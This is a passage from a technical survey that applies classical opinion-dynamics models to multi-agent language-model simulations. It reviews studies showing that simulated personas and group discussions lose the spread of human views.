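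$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij} = 1$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the stance of agent $i$ in round $t$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The weight $w_{ii}$ is the one it gives to its own previous stance. The model assumes that these weights never change and that agents have no memory of where they started.

If each of the five agents gives every stance a weight of 1/5, they all move to the same average, 0.4, in the first round. The variance is then zero, and the stances stop changing.

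When each agent interacts with fewer others, the same averaging rule takes longer but usually still leads to agreement. An average can't be higher than the highest stance or lower than the lowest, so the group's highest stance never rises and its lowest never falls. As long as influence can spread from one extreme to the other, the gap between them closes.

According to *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), agents reach consensus if and only if some power of the weight matrix has a column without zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting stance must influence everyone's current stance. The condition fails if two subgroups read only their own members. It also fails if two agents copy each other and give no weight to themselves, because they then swap positions forever. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that such swapping can't occur if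 every agent gives some weight to its own previous stance. A language agent probably does this when its prompt includes its earlier text.

The group agrees on a weighted mean of the starting stances:

$$x^* = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,x_i(0), \qquad p_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,w_{ij}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = 1$$

French called $p_i$ the social power of agent $i$. By the middle equation, an agent is powerful if powerful agents give its opinion a lot of weight, so $p_i$ measures how central the agent is in the network.

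Suppose each agent in the earlier chain from accountant to worker to teacher to nurse averages its own stance equally with those of its neighbours. The two agents in the middle then have a power of 0.3 each, and the two at the ends have 0.2 each. With starting stances of −1, −⅓, +⅓ and +1, the chain settles at exactly 0. If the order is changed to accountant, nurse, teacher, worker, the same personas with the same starting stances settle at +0.13. This slight lean towards the environment comes only from the change in order.

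How fast disagreement fades depends on the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, the factors by which one round of averaging multiplies certain patterns of stances. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which everyone agrees, which averaging leaves alone. The next largest in absolute size, $\lambda_2$, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly. After $t$ rounds, about $|\lambda_2|^t$ of that disagreement is left. Setting this to one half gives the halving time, which Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, use as their yardstick:

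$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

With $\lambda_2 = 0.9$, the distances between agents' opinions halve about every 6.6 rounds. Variance depends on the squares of these distances, so it halves about every 3.3 rounds.

For the chain of four, $\lambda_2$ is about 0.73 and the halving time is 2.2 rounds. In a ring of 25 agents, where each agent averages its own stance with those of its two neighbours, $\lambda_2$ is about 0.98 and the halving time is about 33 rounds. If the experiment stops after ten rounds, most of the difference between distant parts of the ring remains, although the rule would eventually remove all of it.

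Agents that never change their opinions affect where the group ends up. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example of four agents with starting opinions of −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, in which the agent at 0.6 gives weight only to its own opinion. The other three end up at 0.6. If two such agents hold different opinions, the group can't agree, and an agent that gives equal weight to both ends up halfway between them.

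Real communities often stay divided, but nearly every model based on averaging opinions ended in unanimity, which became an embarrassment for the field. The psychologist Robert Abelson noticed this mismatch in the 1960s and wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome", in which opinion splits into two camps. Much of the later modeling work addresses that question.

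### Attachment to the starting view

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave agents a lasting tie to the view they came with:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At $s_i = 1$ the rule is DeGroot's, and at $s_i = 0$ the agent's opinion never changes. Proskurnikov and Tempo mention that experiments with small and medium-sized human groups have supported this model, unlike most of its rivals.

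Suppose the five agents give half their weight to their starting view and half to the group average. The average stays at 0.4, so each agent goes halfway from its starting stance to 0.4. The end stances are 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.65. Further rounds change nothing, because each agent is already at the point where the pull of the group balances the pull of its own start. Those starts differ, so the balance points differ too. For an arbitrary graph on which every agent is attached to its start, or hears at least indirectly from one that is, the end state is

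$$x(\infty) = (I - SW)^{-1}(I-S)\,x(0)$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights, $S$ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Disagreement lasts in this model, but it may be very small. If all agents have the same susceptibility $s$ and weigh everyone equally, each keeps a weight of $1-s$ on its starting view, and $(1-s)^2$ of the initial variance survives. With a weight of one half, a quarter of the variance survives, so an initial variance of 0.14 falls to 0.035. With a weight of one tenth, only 1% survives, which is too little for any text classifier to distinguish from full agreement.

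A connected group also needs at least two attached agents with different starting views to stay divided. If only the agent at 0.9 is attached, and gives a tenth of its weight to its starting view, all five end at 0.9. The group first gathers near 0.4 and then rises slowly, taking about 34 rounds to cover half of the remaining distance. A short discussion would therefore look like ordinary averaging, even though the group would move to the attached agent's view if the discussion went on long enough.

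Language agents' attachment to their initial opinions depends partly on what the experimenter keeps in the prompt. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitates DeGroot's model by showing agents only the latest messages, and Friedkin and Johnsen's by also keeping each agent's first message in the prompt. A persona that states an opinion may work the same way, since the agent rereads it every round.

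Attachment to a starting opinion preserves less diversity if each discussion starts from the end of the previous one. With half weight on the start, each discussion cuts the variance of the five agents' opinions to a quarter of its previous value, from 0.14 to 0.035, then to about 0.009, and so on towards zero. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, analyse a richer version in which a vote follows each discussion, and agents become more or less stubborn in the next one depending on how far their opinions are from the result. They prove that opinions on any fixed, strongly connected network settle, and they give a condition on the starting opinions under which the group reaches consensus exponentially fast. If everyone reads everyone and the agents are about equally stubborn, an agent that has begun to compromise never goes back to refusing. Stable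 Alignment has a similar structure, since its agents store each revised answer and later have to stay consistent with that answer rather than their original view.

### Listening only to similar views

People often discount opinions that are far from their own. In bounded-confidence models, an agent takes account of another only if their stances differ by at most a fixed amount, the confidence bound. Two groups of researchers arrived at this idea independently around 2000, as Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, recounts. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, all agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of the stances within its bound $d$, including its own:

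$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_j(t)-x_i(t)| \le d\,\}$$

With a bound of 0.3, the agents at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are influenced only by one another and converge on 0.1. Those at 0.8 and 0.9 converge on 0.85. The two clusters stay where they are because the 0.75 gap between them exceeds the bound.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) shows why a gap wider than $d$ between neighbouring stances never narrows. The agent just below the gap can hear only agents at or below its own position, so it can't move up. The agent just above the gap can't move down, for the same reason. The paper also shows that the process always stops after a finite number of rounds, with any two agents either in exact agreement or more than $d$ apart.

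In the five-agent group, the only wide gap is between 0.2 and 0.8. Any bound from 0.1 to just under 0.6 leads to the same two clusters, so making the agents more open-minded within that range would not change the outcome. At a bound of 0.6, the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 influence each other, which brings the whole group together at about 0.38 within three rounds.

A group can also split when there is no gap at the start. Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a bound of 0.2, so that each can hear its immediate neighbours. The two end agents hear from one side only, so they move inwards and bunch up with their neighbours. Each bunch then pulls the nearer middle agent more strongly than the other middle agent does. After five rounds the two middle agents are too far apart to hear each other, and the group ends in two clusters, at 0.33 and 0.67. Without the agent at 1, the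 other five would have agreed on 0.4.

Larger groups are even less predictable. A common conjecture is that stances spread evenly from 0 to 1 end in about $1/(2d)$ clusters, where $d$ is the bound, so a larger bound should give fewer clusters. In a simulation of 100 agents by Proskurnikov and Tempo, raising the bound from 0.2 to 0.25 reduced the number of clusters from two to one, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 increased the number from seven to eight, and raising it from 0.11 to 0.12 increased it from three to four.

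Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their colleagues applied the same idea to conversations between two people. At each step, a random pair meets, and if their stances are within the bound, each moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other, with $\mu$ at most one half. Both move by the same amount, so the group mean never changes. The five agents again end at 0.1 and 0.85 with a bound of 0.3, though only after many meetings. *Opinion dynamics* describes how the outcome in larger groups depends on how fast agents move. If they move slowly, moderates stay in the middle long enough to bring distant agents into the centre, but if they move fast, moderates leave the middle early and strand others at the extremes.

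The table puts the end states side by side. For the entropy, every distinct stance counts as its own category.

| Rule | End stances | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.14 | 2.32 |
| DeGroot, equal weights | 0.4 for all | 0 | 0 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, half weight on the start | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6, 0.65 | 0.035 | 2.32 |
| Hegselmann-Krause, bound 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.135 | 0.97 |

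Attachment to initial opinions removes three quarters of the variance but eliminates no positions. Bounded confidence removes hardly any variance but reduces five positions to two. If a developer wants data that cover the range of reasonable answers, the loss of positions may well be more serious, and measuring variance alone would not reveal it.

*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) calls one final cluster "consensus", two "polarization" and more than two "fragmentation". The two clusters here lie on opposite sides of the neutral point, 0.5, but their members' mean distance from it is 0.38 at both the start and the end, so they have not become more extreme on average.

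### Why averaging cannot leave the starting range

All these rules share a limit that takes only a few lines to prove. Let $m$ be the lowest and $M$ the highest starting stance, and suppose that every stance in round $t$ lies between them. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so

$$m = \sum_j w_{ij}\,m \;\le\; \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) \;\le\; \sum_j w_{ij}\,M = M$$

and every stance in the next round lies between $m$ and $M$ too. The stances are in this range at the start, so they are in it in every round. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule adds the agent's own starting stance to the average, but that also lies in the range. In the bounded-confidence models the weights change from round to round, but they still sum to 1 and are never negative.

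If all agents start between 0.6 and 0.8, none of these models allows the group to end at 0.95. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) use this bound to argue for a different model, in which a hidden internal belief pulls on each agent regardless of what the others write.

The range bound can be tested only if a group's starting opinions don't span the whole scale. A group with members at both ends can't violate the bound, whatever is moving the agents. The measurement also has to be accurate enough. With labels as error-prone as those of Fadel and colleagues, a single agent one step outside the starting range is weak evidence against the bound. A whole group that settles outside the range would be much harder to attribute to labeling error.

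### Repulsion and reinforcement

To get stances more extreme than those at the start, a model has to drop averaging. One way is to let agents push each other apart. In a model by Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard, agents with similar stances attract each other as in Deffuant's model, but if the distance exceeds a second threshold $r$, each moves away:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) - \mu\,[x_j(t) - x_i(t)]$$

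Repulsion would move the stances apart forever, so modellers usually stop them at the ends of the scale. If the five agents attract each other when their stances are up to 0.3 apart and repel each other beyond that, every meeting between the two sides drives them further apart. The group ends with three agents at 0 and two at 1, and the variance rises from 0.14 to 0.24, close to its maximum.

*Opinion dynamics* reports a proof that when a single threshold separates attraction from repulsion, opinions can settle only into complete agreement or two uniform camps. A group of repelling agents therefore keeps its variance but loses every position between the poles.

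In another family of models, agents respond to the direction of an argument. An agent that reads a pro-environment argument becomes more pro-environment, even if it already holds a stronger view than the author. This would explain how a whole jury can move towards a harsher award. Averaging can't produce that result, because it would pull the harshest juror back towards the others.

In a well-known version by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache, each agent holds a fixed number of arguments, and its stance is the balance between those for and those against. When two agents talk, one adopts an argument from the other and drops one of its own. Agents are more likely to talk to others with similar stances.

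Suppose that three quarters of all the arguments in a group favour the environment and that partners, arguments and replacements are chosen at random. The balance drifts by chance until all arguments are on one side. They all end up favouring the environment with a probability of 75%, equal to their initial share, and otherwise all oppose it. DeGroot's rule with equal weights would leave the group at the three-quarter mark every time. If agents strongly prefer similar partners, the group can instead split into two camps, each with only its own arguments. The split lasts because the two camps no longer talk to each other.

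This model resembles consensus collapse more closely than the others do. An argument can disappear because its last holder happens to replace it with another, even though nobody has answered it.

Reinforcement can also work without separate arguments. A model by Fabian Baumann and colleagues uses a scale on which neutral is 0, and stances change continuously:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + K\sum_j A_{ij}(t)\tanh(\alpha x_j)$$

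The first term moves an agent's opinion back to neutral as the agent forgets. The second moves it in the direction of the opinions the agent currently hears, where $A_{ij}(t)$ records who hears whom, $K$ is the strength of influence and $\alpha$ is how controversial the topic is. The function tanh is steep near zero and flat further out, so even a mild opinion has a strong influence when the topic is controversial.

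For a group in which everyone has the same stance $x$, the equation reduces to $dx/dt = -x + k\tanh(\alpha x)$, where $k$ is the total influence on an agent. The group drifts to neutral if $k\alpha$ is below 1, but neutral is unstable if $k\alpha$ is above 1. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, a group whose members all start at a mild +0.1 moves to about +0.96, becoming extreme even though its members had no disagreement to resolve.

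When agents reinforce one another's opinions, who hears whom largely determines whether they converge on one side or polarize. In Baumann's model, agents that mostly hear their own side form two opposed camps. In a closely related model by Evans and Fu, agents end in one-sided agreement when their preference for like-minded contacts is weak. A simulated society in which every agent reads every other is therefore unlikely to polarize, even if its agents reinforce one another.

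Biased reading can have a similar effect. In a rule by Pranav Dandekar and colleagues, an agent weighs evidence more heavily if it fits the agent's existing view. For an agent at $x$ on the scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to itself and to a text at $s$, the new stance is

$$x' = \frac{x + x^b s}{1 + x^b s + (1-x)^b(1-s)}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the bias. Let an agent at 0.8 read a perfectly balanced text, with $s = 0.5$. Without bias ($b = 0$) it moves to 0.65, as in DeGroot's model. At $b = 1$ it stays at 0.8, and at $b = 2$ it moves up to about 0.84. The agent has read both sides fairly presented and come out more convinced. Developers who hope to preserve moderation by adding balanced summaries to a discussion are assuming that $b$ is small.

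### Predictions for language agents

If agents are sufficiently connected, DeGroot's rule removes all disagreement, while Friedkin and Johnsen's leaves some if two or more agents stay attached to different starting stances. A short experiment can fail to distinguish the two outcomes. At $\lambda_2 = 0.9$, for example, a group moving towards full agreement still has about half its variance after three rounds. Looking at individual updates is safer. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) does this by estimating how much an agent's new stance depends on its first stance, its previous one and its neighbours' mean. A large weight on the first stance suggests lasting attachment.

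The speed of convergence is a separate test of whether agents average their opinions. If they do, changing the interaction graph while holding the personas and topic constant should change the halving time by the amount the formula gives. A model could predict the speed correctly and the final position incorrectly, or the reverse. A developer could also use the halving time to estimate how many rounds a group can talk before it loses most of its variety.

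An outside pull on the group should be easiest to detect in the opinion it agrees on. DeGroot's rule predicts that this opinion will be the mean of the agents' starting views, weighted by social power, so moving an agent to a more central position in the network should move the result towards that agent's starting view. If the weights are equal and the starting stances are symmetric around neutral, the group should end at neutral.

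An even broader test is to reflect every starting stance about neutral, so that the strongest supporter of growth becomes the strongest supporter of the environment, while keeping the graph and the weights the same. All the models above then predict the mirror image of the original outcome, or of the original spread of outcomes if chance plays a part. None of them fits a group that ends in favour of the environment from both sets of starting stances. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that biases independent of the starting opinions lie outside Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

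The solo reference helps to separate these explanations. An agent that averages its stance only with itself stays where it is, and one that moves away only from distant views has no reason to move. Under reinforcement, an agent that rereads its own case should become more extreme. In the experiments of Fadel and colleagues, the variance among solo agents fell, which none of these explanations predicts. This suggests that agents are pulled towards a common point even before they read what others wrote.

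For alignment data, the most important prediction is that the outcome depends on who took part. With equal weights, replacing the agent at 0 with one at 0.5 should raise the opinion on which the five agents agree from 0.4 to 0.5. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a bound of 0.3, the same replacement should have a larger effect. It can bring the whole group to agreement, because the new agent is close enough to influence agents on both sides of the gap. An experimenter can test this by replacing agents one at a time. If groups with very different members keep reaching the same answer, that answer carries little information about the people the personas describe.

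## How different the agents are before they talk

All the models of opinion change take the starting stances as given. In a simulated society, a language model has to produce those stances from the personas, so a group can lose much of its variety before any agent reads another's text. A developer who tracks variance only from the first round onwards will miss that loss.

### One model behind every persona

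A developer who writes 25 personas changes the role in the prompt 25 times, but the same model with the same prior answers each time. Let $h_i$ be the stance of the person whom persona $i$ describes, $m$ the model's prior, and $a$, between 0 and 1, the strength of its pull. A simple formula for the agent's first stance is

$$x_i(0) = (1-a)\,h_i + a\,m + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is an error that affects only this agent. In a larger group, the individual errors average out, but the pull of the prior does not. The group mean is off by $a(m-\bar{h})$ whether there are 25 personas or 25,000. People share influences too, such as a newspaper they all read, but those influences are already part of the $h_i$ that the simulation is meant to reproduce.

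The personas of the accountant, the worker, the teacher and the nurse call for positions of −1, −⅓, +⅓ and +1. If the model leans towards the environment ($m = 0.5$), the pull is one half and there are no individual errors, the agents start at −0.25, +0.08, +0.42 and +0.75. The variance falls from 0.56 to 0.14, and three of the four agents already favour the environment, although the personas were balanced. With equal weights, averaging would bring them all to +0.25, and an observer might attribute this result to the discussion when it came from the prior.

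The formula assumes that the prior pulls every persona towards one point with the same strength, but comparisons with survey data show a more complicated pattern.

### Simulated respondents and the people they stand for

To test a persona, researchers can give a model the details of a real survey respondent and compare its answers with the respondent's. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the early results. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that models prompted with demographic details reproduced aggregate patterns in US political surveys, and Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions were closer to those of some demographic groups than others.

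Newer models still give answers that vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) had GPT-5.4 answer as 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Each persona listed 14 demographic facts, and the 27 questions covered immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately close to the human ones, but the standard deviation was only 23–24% of the human figure on average, and a question at that average has about 6% of the human variance.

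On eight questions, the simulated answers did not vary. Seven of these concern acts such as theft and bribery, which most real respondents also condemn. The loss of variation on immigration is more worrying. When asked whether immigrants fill important job vacancies, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), people averaged 1.24 with a standard deviation of 0.87, while simulated respondents averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. Answers about homosexuality kept more variation, at 66–70% of the human standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that this is because the model represents homosexuality as a contested moral issue in Singapore. If so, developers who test their agents only on well-known controversies will overestimate how much the agents disagree on other topics.

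*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) shows which part of human disagreement is missing from models' answers. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each persona gave the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Two models then answered 15 other questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate. The table divides the variance of the answers into a part that the persona predicts and a remainder, with the human variance set to 1.

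| Who answered | Predictable from the persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

About four fifths of human disagreement can't be predicted from the profile, and the models reproduce little of it. They also exaggerate the part the profile does predict. Two simulated accountants with the same profile would therefore disagree too little, and an accountant and a nurse would disagree too predictably. The models' prior favours one answer overall, but it also links kinds of people to stereotyped opinions, so a group of stereotyped agents can have a total variance close to the human one.

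Running the model repeatedly doesn't recover the differences between individuals. The variance across repeated runs of GPT-5-mini was only 12% of the variance in human answers that personas don't predict. Each model's answers had a correlation of less than 0.3 with those of the person behind the persona. Some of the unpredicted human variance is measurement noise, because people answer surveys inconsistently. But even if noise made up half of all human variance, the persona would predict only about 38% of the rest, compared with around 70% of the variance in each model's answers.

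The personas that included answers about values produced far more spread than Lam and colleagues' demographic personas. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differed, but it suggests that much of a simulated society's initial variety comes from what the developer wrote into the prompts. Training on survey data helps somewhat. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model trained on an earlier wave of a survey could predict which questions would divide people most, but still underestimated how much they would disagree.

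Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) had 36 models rate the daily psychological states of 300 simulated employees over six workdays. Most models got the direction of known relationships right, such as the link between neuroticism and low engagement, but did not match the distribution of human ratings. Model size had little to do with how closely the ratings followed human norms.

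### Agents with cultural value profiles

An agent in a discussion has to express its values over many turns, which is harder than choosing a survey answer. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested this in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* with 1,238 agents based on World Values Survey respondents from eight cultural regions. Each persona combined demographic details with a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression.

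Pairs of agents from different cultures discussed 15 topics linked to their occupations, including irrigation limits, the retirement age and AI in recruitment. Each agent had about six conversations on average, and a summary of each went into its memory. A separate model then judged the agent's values twice, once from its first two conversations and once from its whole history. Drift means a change between these two judgements. Under the strict standard, an agent counted as faithful if it leaned towards its assigned side. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced position.

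| Model | Faithful at first (strict) | Faithful at first (lenient) | Drift (strict) | Drift (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

More than half the agents failed the strict standard in their first two conversations, and few changed afterwards. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

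The share of moderates (agents with balanced positions on both scales) fell from 19.8% of the assigned profiles to between 6.6% and 13.0% of the final ones, depending on the model. The share of agents who were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. All three models moved the group in the same direction, which is what a shared prior would produce. The topics could also explain the shift, because many concern jobs, prices and pensions, and a judge may read any worry about income as a survival value.

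A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of unfaithfulness, raising the odds by a factor of 3.3 to 5.0. Atif and colleagues assigned the styles at random, so the instruction to persuade probably caused the difference. This is a concern for any system that tells its agents to win an argument.

Without demographic details, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. That test used 82 agents, chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly. The full sample had a larger share of moderates, so part of the gain may come from the different mix of agents.

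The measurements are rough, since the judge's agreement with two human annotators on 40 conversations was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drift figures are probably too low, because the agents' prompt described values as "deeply ingrained", the judgement of the whole history included the first two conversations, and the judge gave both verdicts in a single reply. The first two conversations also don't show what an agent was like before it talked, because by the end of them it had taken part in about 19 turns. The study shows that the failure appears early, but showing that it appears before the agents influence each other would require a first answer that each agent wrote alone.

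The human baseline, a set of real conversations on similar topics, covers only style and content. GPT-4o's agents resembled one another in style more than the people did, but all three models' agents differed more in content than the people did. Varied content therefore doesn't guarantee that agents hold their assigned values. The baseline doesn't measure how often a judge would recover a real person's survey profile from two conversations, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's 56% failure rate is due to the agents and how much to the difficulty of the task.

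### Different models, similar answers

Using several models may not avoid a shared prior, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then computed the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

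These figures are less dramatic than they look, because Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference, and those have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A smaller effect remains, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The answers also look concentrated when ideas are counted directly. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline.

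Embeddings cause the same difficulty in small groups. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave three copies of one model the roles of methodical solver, sceptical verifier and concise expert, and had them solve 100 school arithmetic problems. The embeddings of their written reasoning had a mean cosine similarity of 0.888, or 0.908 with a different embedding model. The effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the embeddings cover, was 2.17 out of 3 in the first case. This adds little information, because three embeddings whose similarities all equal 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2.

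We can learn little about values from this result. Three people who solve an arithmetic problem correctly also write down much the same numbers and steps, and the roles differed in working style rather than moral outlook. Patel acknowledges that embeddings partly confuse a shared topic with shared reasoning. Embeddings can also miss opposite stances, so a test of values needs stance labels. For example, "The government should put the environment first" and "the government should not put the environment first" have nearly the same wording.

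The survey comparisons are more relevant because they show that different models can share a bias. The two models that Suchecki and Florès tested came from different developers, yet both exaggerated the role of the persona. The three models that Atif and colleagues tested all favoured survival values. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites a study of six models in which agreement between models could hide shared errors. Mixing models helps to the extent that their errors differ, and a developer can find out whether they do only by comparing the models' answers with human answers.

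### What richer personas achieve

Some simulations do much better. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites agents conditioned on two-hour interviews with real people. The agents predicted those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a large US survey, 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. This is strong evidence that a persona can capture an individual, although a two-hour interview for each agent removes much of the cost advantage of simulation. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) mentions simulations that predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But those effects are averages, so agents could predict them well and still disagree with each other too little.

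The best recent result on values comes from *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which built personas for 480 World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. A model read each person's demographic details and answers in 13 areas of value, then wrote a summary for each area. The combined summaries became the persona. When the agents filled in the questionnaire, 90.78% of their answers matched the general tendency of the person's own.

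That figure mostly measures whether the agents can use what the persona already contains. In a harder test, the researchers removed one area of value from the profile and asked about it. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for an earlier method that lists a person's answers as plain statements. Removing demographic details made almost no difference when the profile included the relevant values, but it lowered accuracy on the missing areas to 54.8%. These results fit the improvement that Atif and colleagues saw when they removed demographic details. An agent with direct evidence of a person's values has little need for demographics, which may only introduce stereotypes.

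Agents with detailed profiles can also keep views that differ from the model's prior during a discussion, at least on a topic that the profile covers. Wang and colleagues had eight agents debate for 40 rounds whether to accept newcomers, together with the same model without a persona. The model without a persona stayed the most welcoming throughout, while the agents based on a native-born American and a native-born Russian stayed below 50 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100.

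Other gaps are harder to close by adding detail to the personas. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews studies in which agents with life stories still failed to reproduce how people's answers to different questions correlate. Such agents might match the public on climate and on taxation separately, but combine the two views in ways that few people do.

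### Checks before the first exchange

Agreement at the end of a discussion is informative only if the agents disagreed at the start, and for reasons connected to the people they represent. The basic check is to have each agent answer alone and compare its answer with that of the person it represents. The persona must not already state that answer, or the test measures copying. Several agents should share each profile so that the developer can compare how much their answers vary with how much the answers of similar people vary.

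The developer should also ask the model the question without a persona to get its default answer. If the agents' errors are mostly in the direction of that answer, the model's prior is probably the cause. However, distance from the default doesn't by itself show fidelity. In the debate about newcomers, personas that listed survey answers moved agents further from the default than written summaries did (34 points against 31), but the judges scored them lower on alignment with the person's values (84 against 92).

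Suppose a developer builds 25 personas from survey respondents, 12 of whom put growth first. Only five of the agents put growth first when they answer alone, and none does after the discussion. Seven of the twelve positions were lost when the model read the personas, so only the other five can have been lost afterwards. Comparing the group run with the solo run can't reveal the first loss, because both start from the same narrowed set of answers. Fadel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing symmetric starting stances. This is a sound way to study discussion, but the initial balance then reflects their choice rather than the views of a public.

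## How much disagreement is lost in discussion

Fadel and colleagues found that disagreement among agents, measured by the variance of their stances, fell by between 70% and 86% over ten rounds of discussion, depending on the network, compared with 44% when the same agents ran alone.

### Groups and the same agents alone

In each run, 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether a country's politics should move to the left. All 25 ran on the same small open model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). Three random seeds set the starting stances, which gave 36 combinations of model, topic and seed. For each combination, the researchers generated the first round once and then continued it four times, once with every agent alone and once in each of three networks. Any difference between the four final variances must therefore have arisen after the first round.

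In the fully connected network, each agent read the other 24. In the small-world network, each agent read its six nearest neighbours on a ring, except that about a tenth of the links led to random agents instead. The block network had two communities, of 13 and 12 agents, with about four fifths of the links inside a community. Agents in the small-world and block networks read six or seven others on average.

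| Condition | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Mean loss per run | Runs below the solo reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% | – |
| Fully connected | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 |
| Small-world | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 |
| Two blocks | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 |

Groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. On average, a group lost 0.46 of variance and the solo agents lost 0.25, so a little over half of the groups' apparent convergence would have happened without discussion.

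The additional loss did not come from compromise, which would have reduced the agents' mean distance from neutral. In the groups, that distance rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while among solo agents it fell to 0.60. The smaller side typically started with 12 of the 25 agents, but in 53 of the 108 group runs it ended with none. In 21 of those 53, all the agents ended with the same label, which was always either "strongly for" or "strongly against".

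Averaging can't explain this result, because groups with balanced starting stances would settle near neutral. Lasting attachment to starting views doesn't fit the result either. The prompt repeated each agent's initial belief in every round, and it described 13 of the 25 agents as giving more weight to information that supports their beliefs. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, such agents would keep different stances, unless their attachment was too weak to show on a seven-step scale.

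The size of the loss depended on the model. In the fully connected network, the loss beyond the solo reference averaged 0.355 for Llama and 0.133 for Qwen. No group of Qwen agents became unanimous, and 23 of the 36 Qwen groups kept a minority of one to six agents. The outcome also depended on chance. Fadel and colleagues sorted the final states into five classes, from full consensus to no loss beyond solo, and the three seeds produced the same class in only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network. In 28 of the 36, the three seeds gave the same result on whether the group ended below its solo reference. The experiments therefore support the claim that these agents lose variety by reading one another much better than they support any prediction of how a particular discussion will end.

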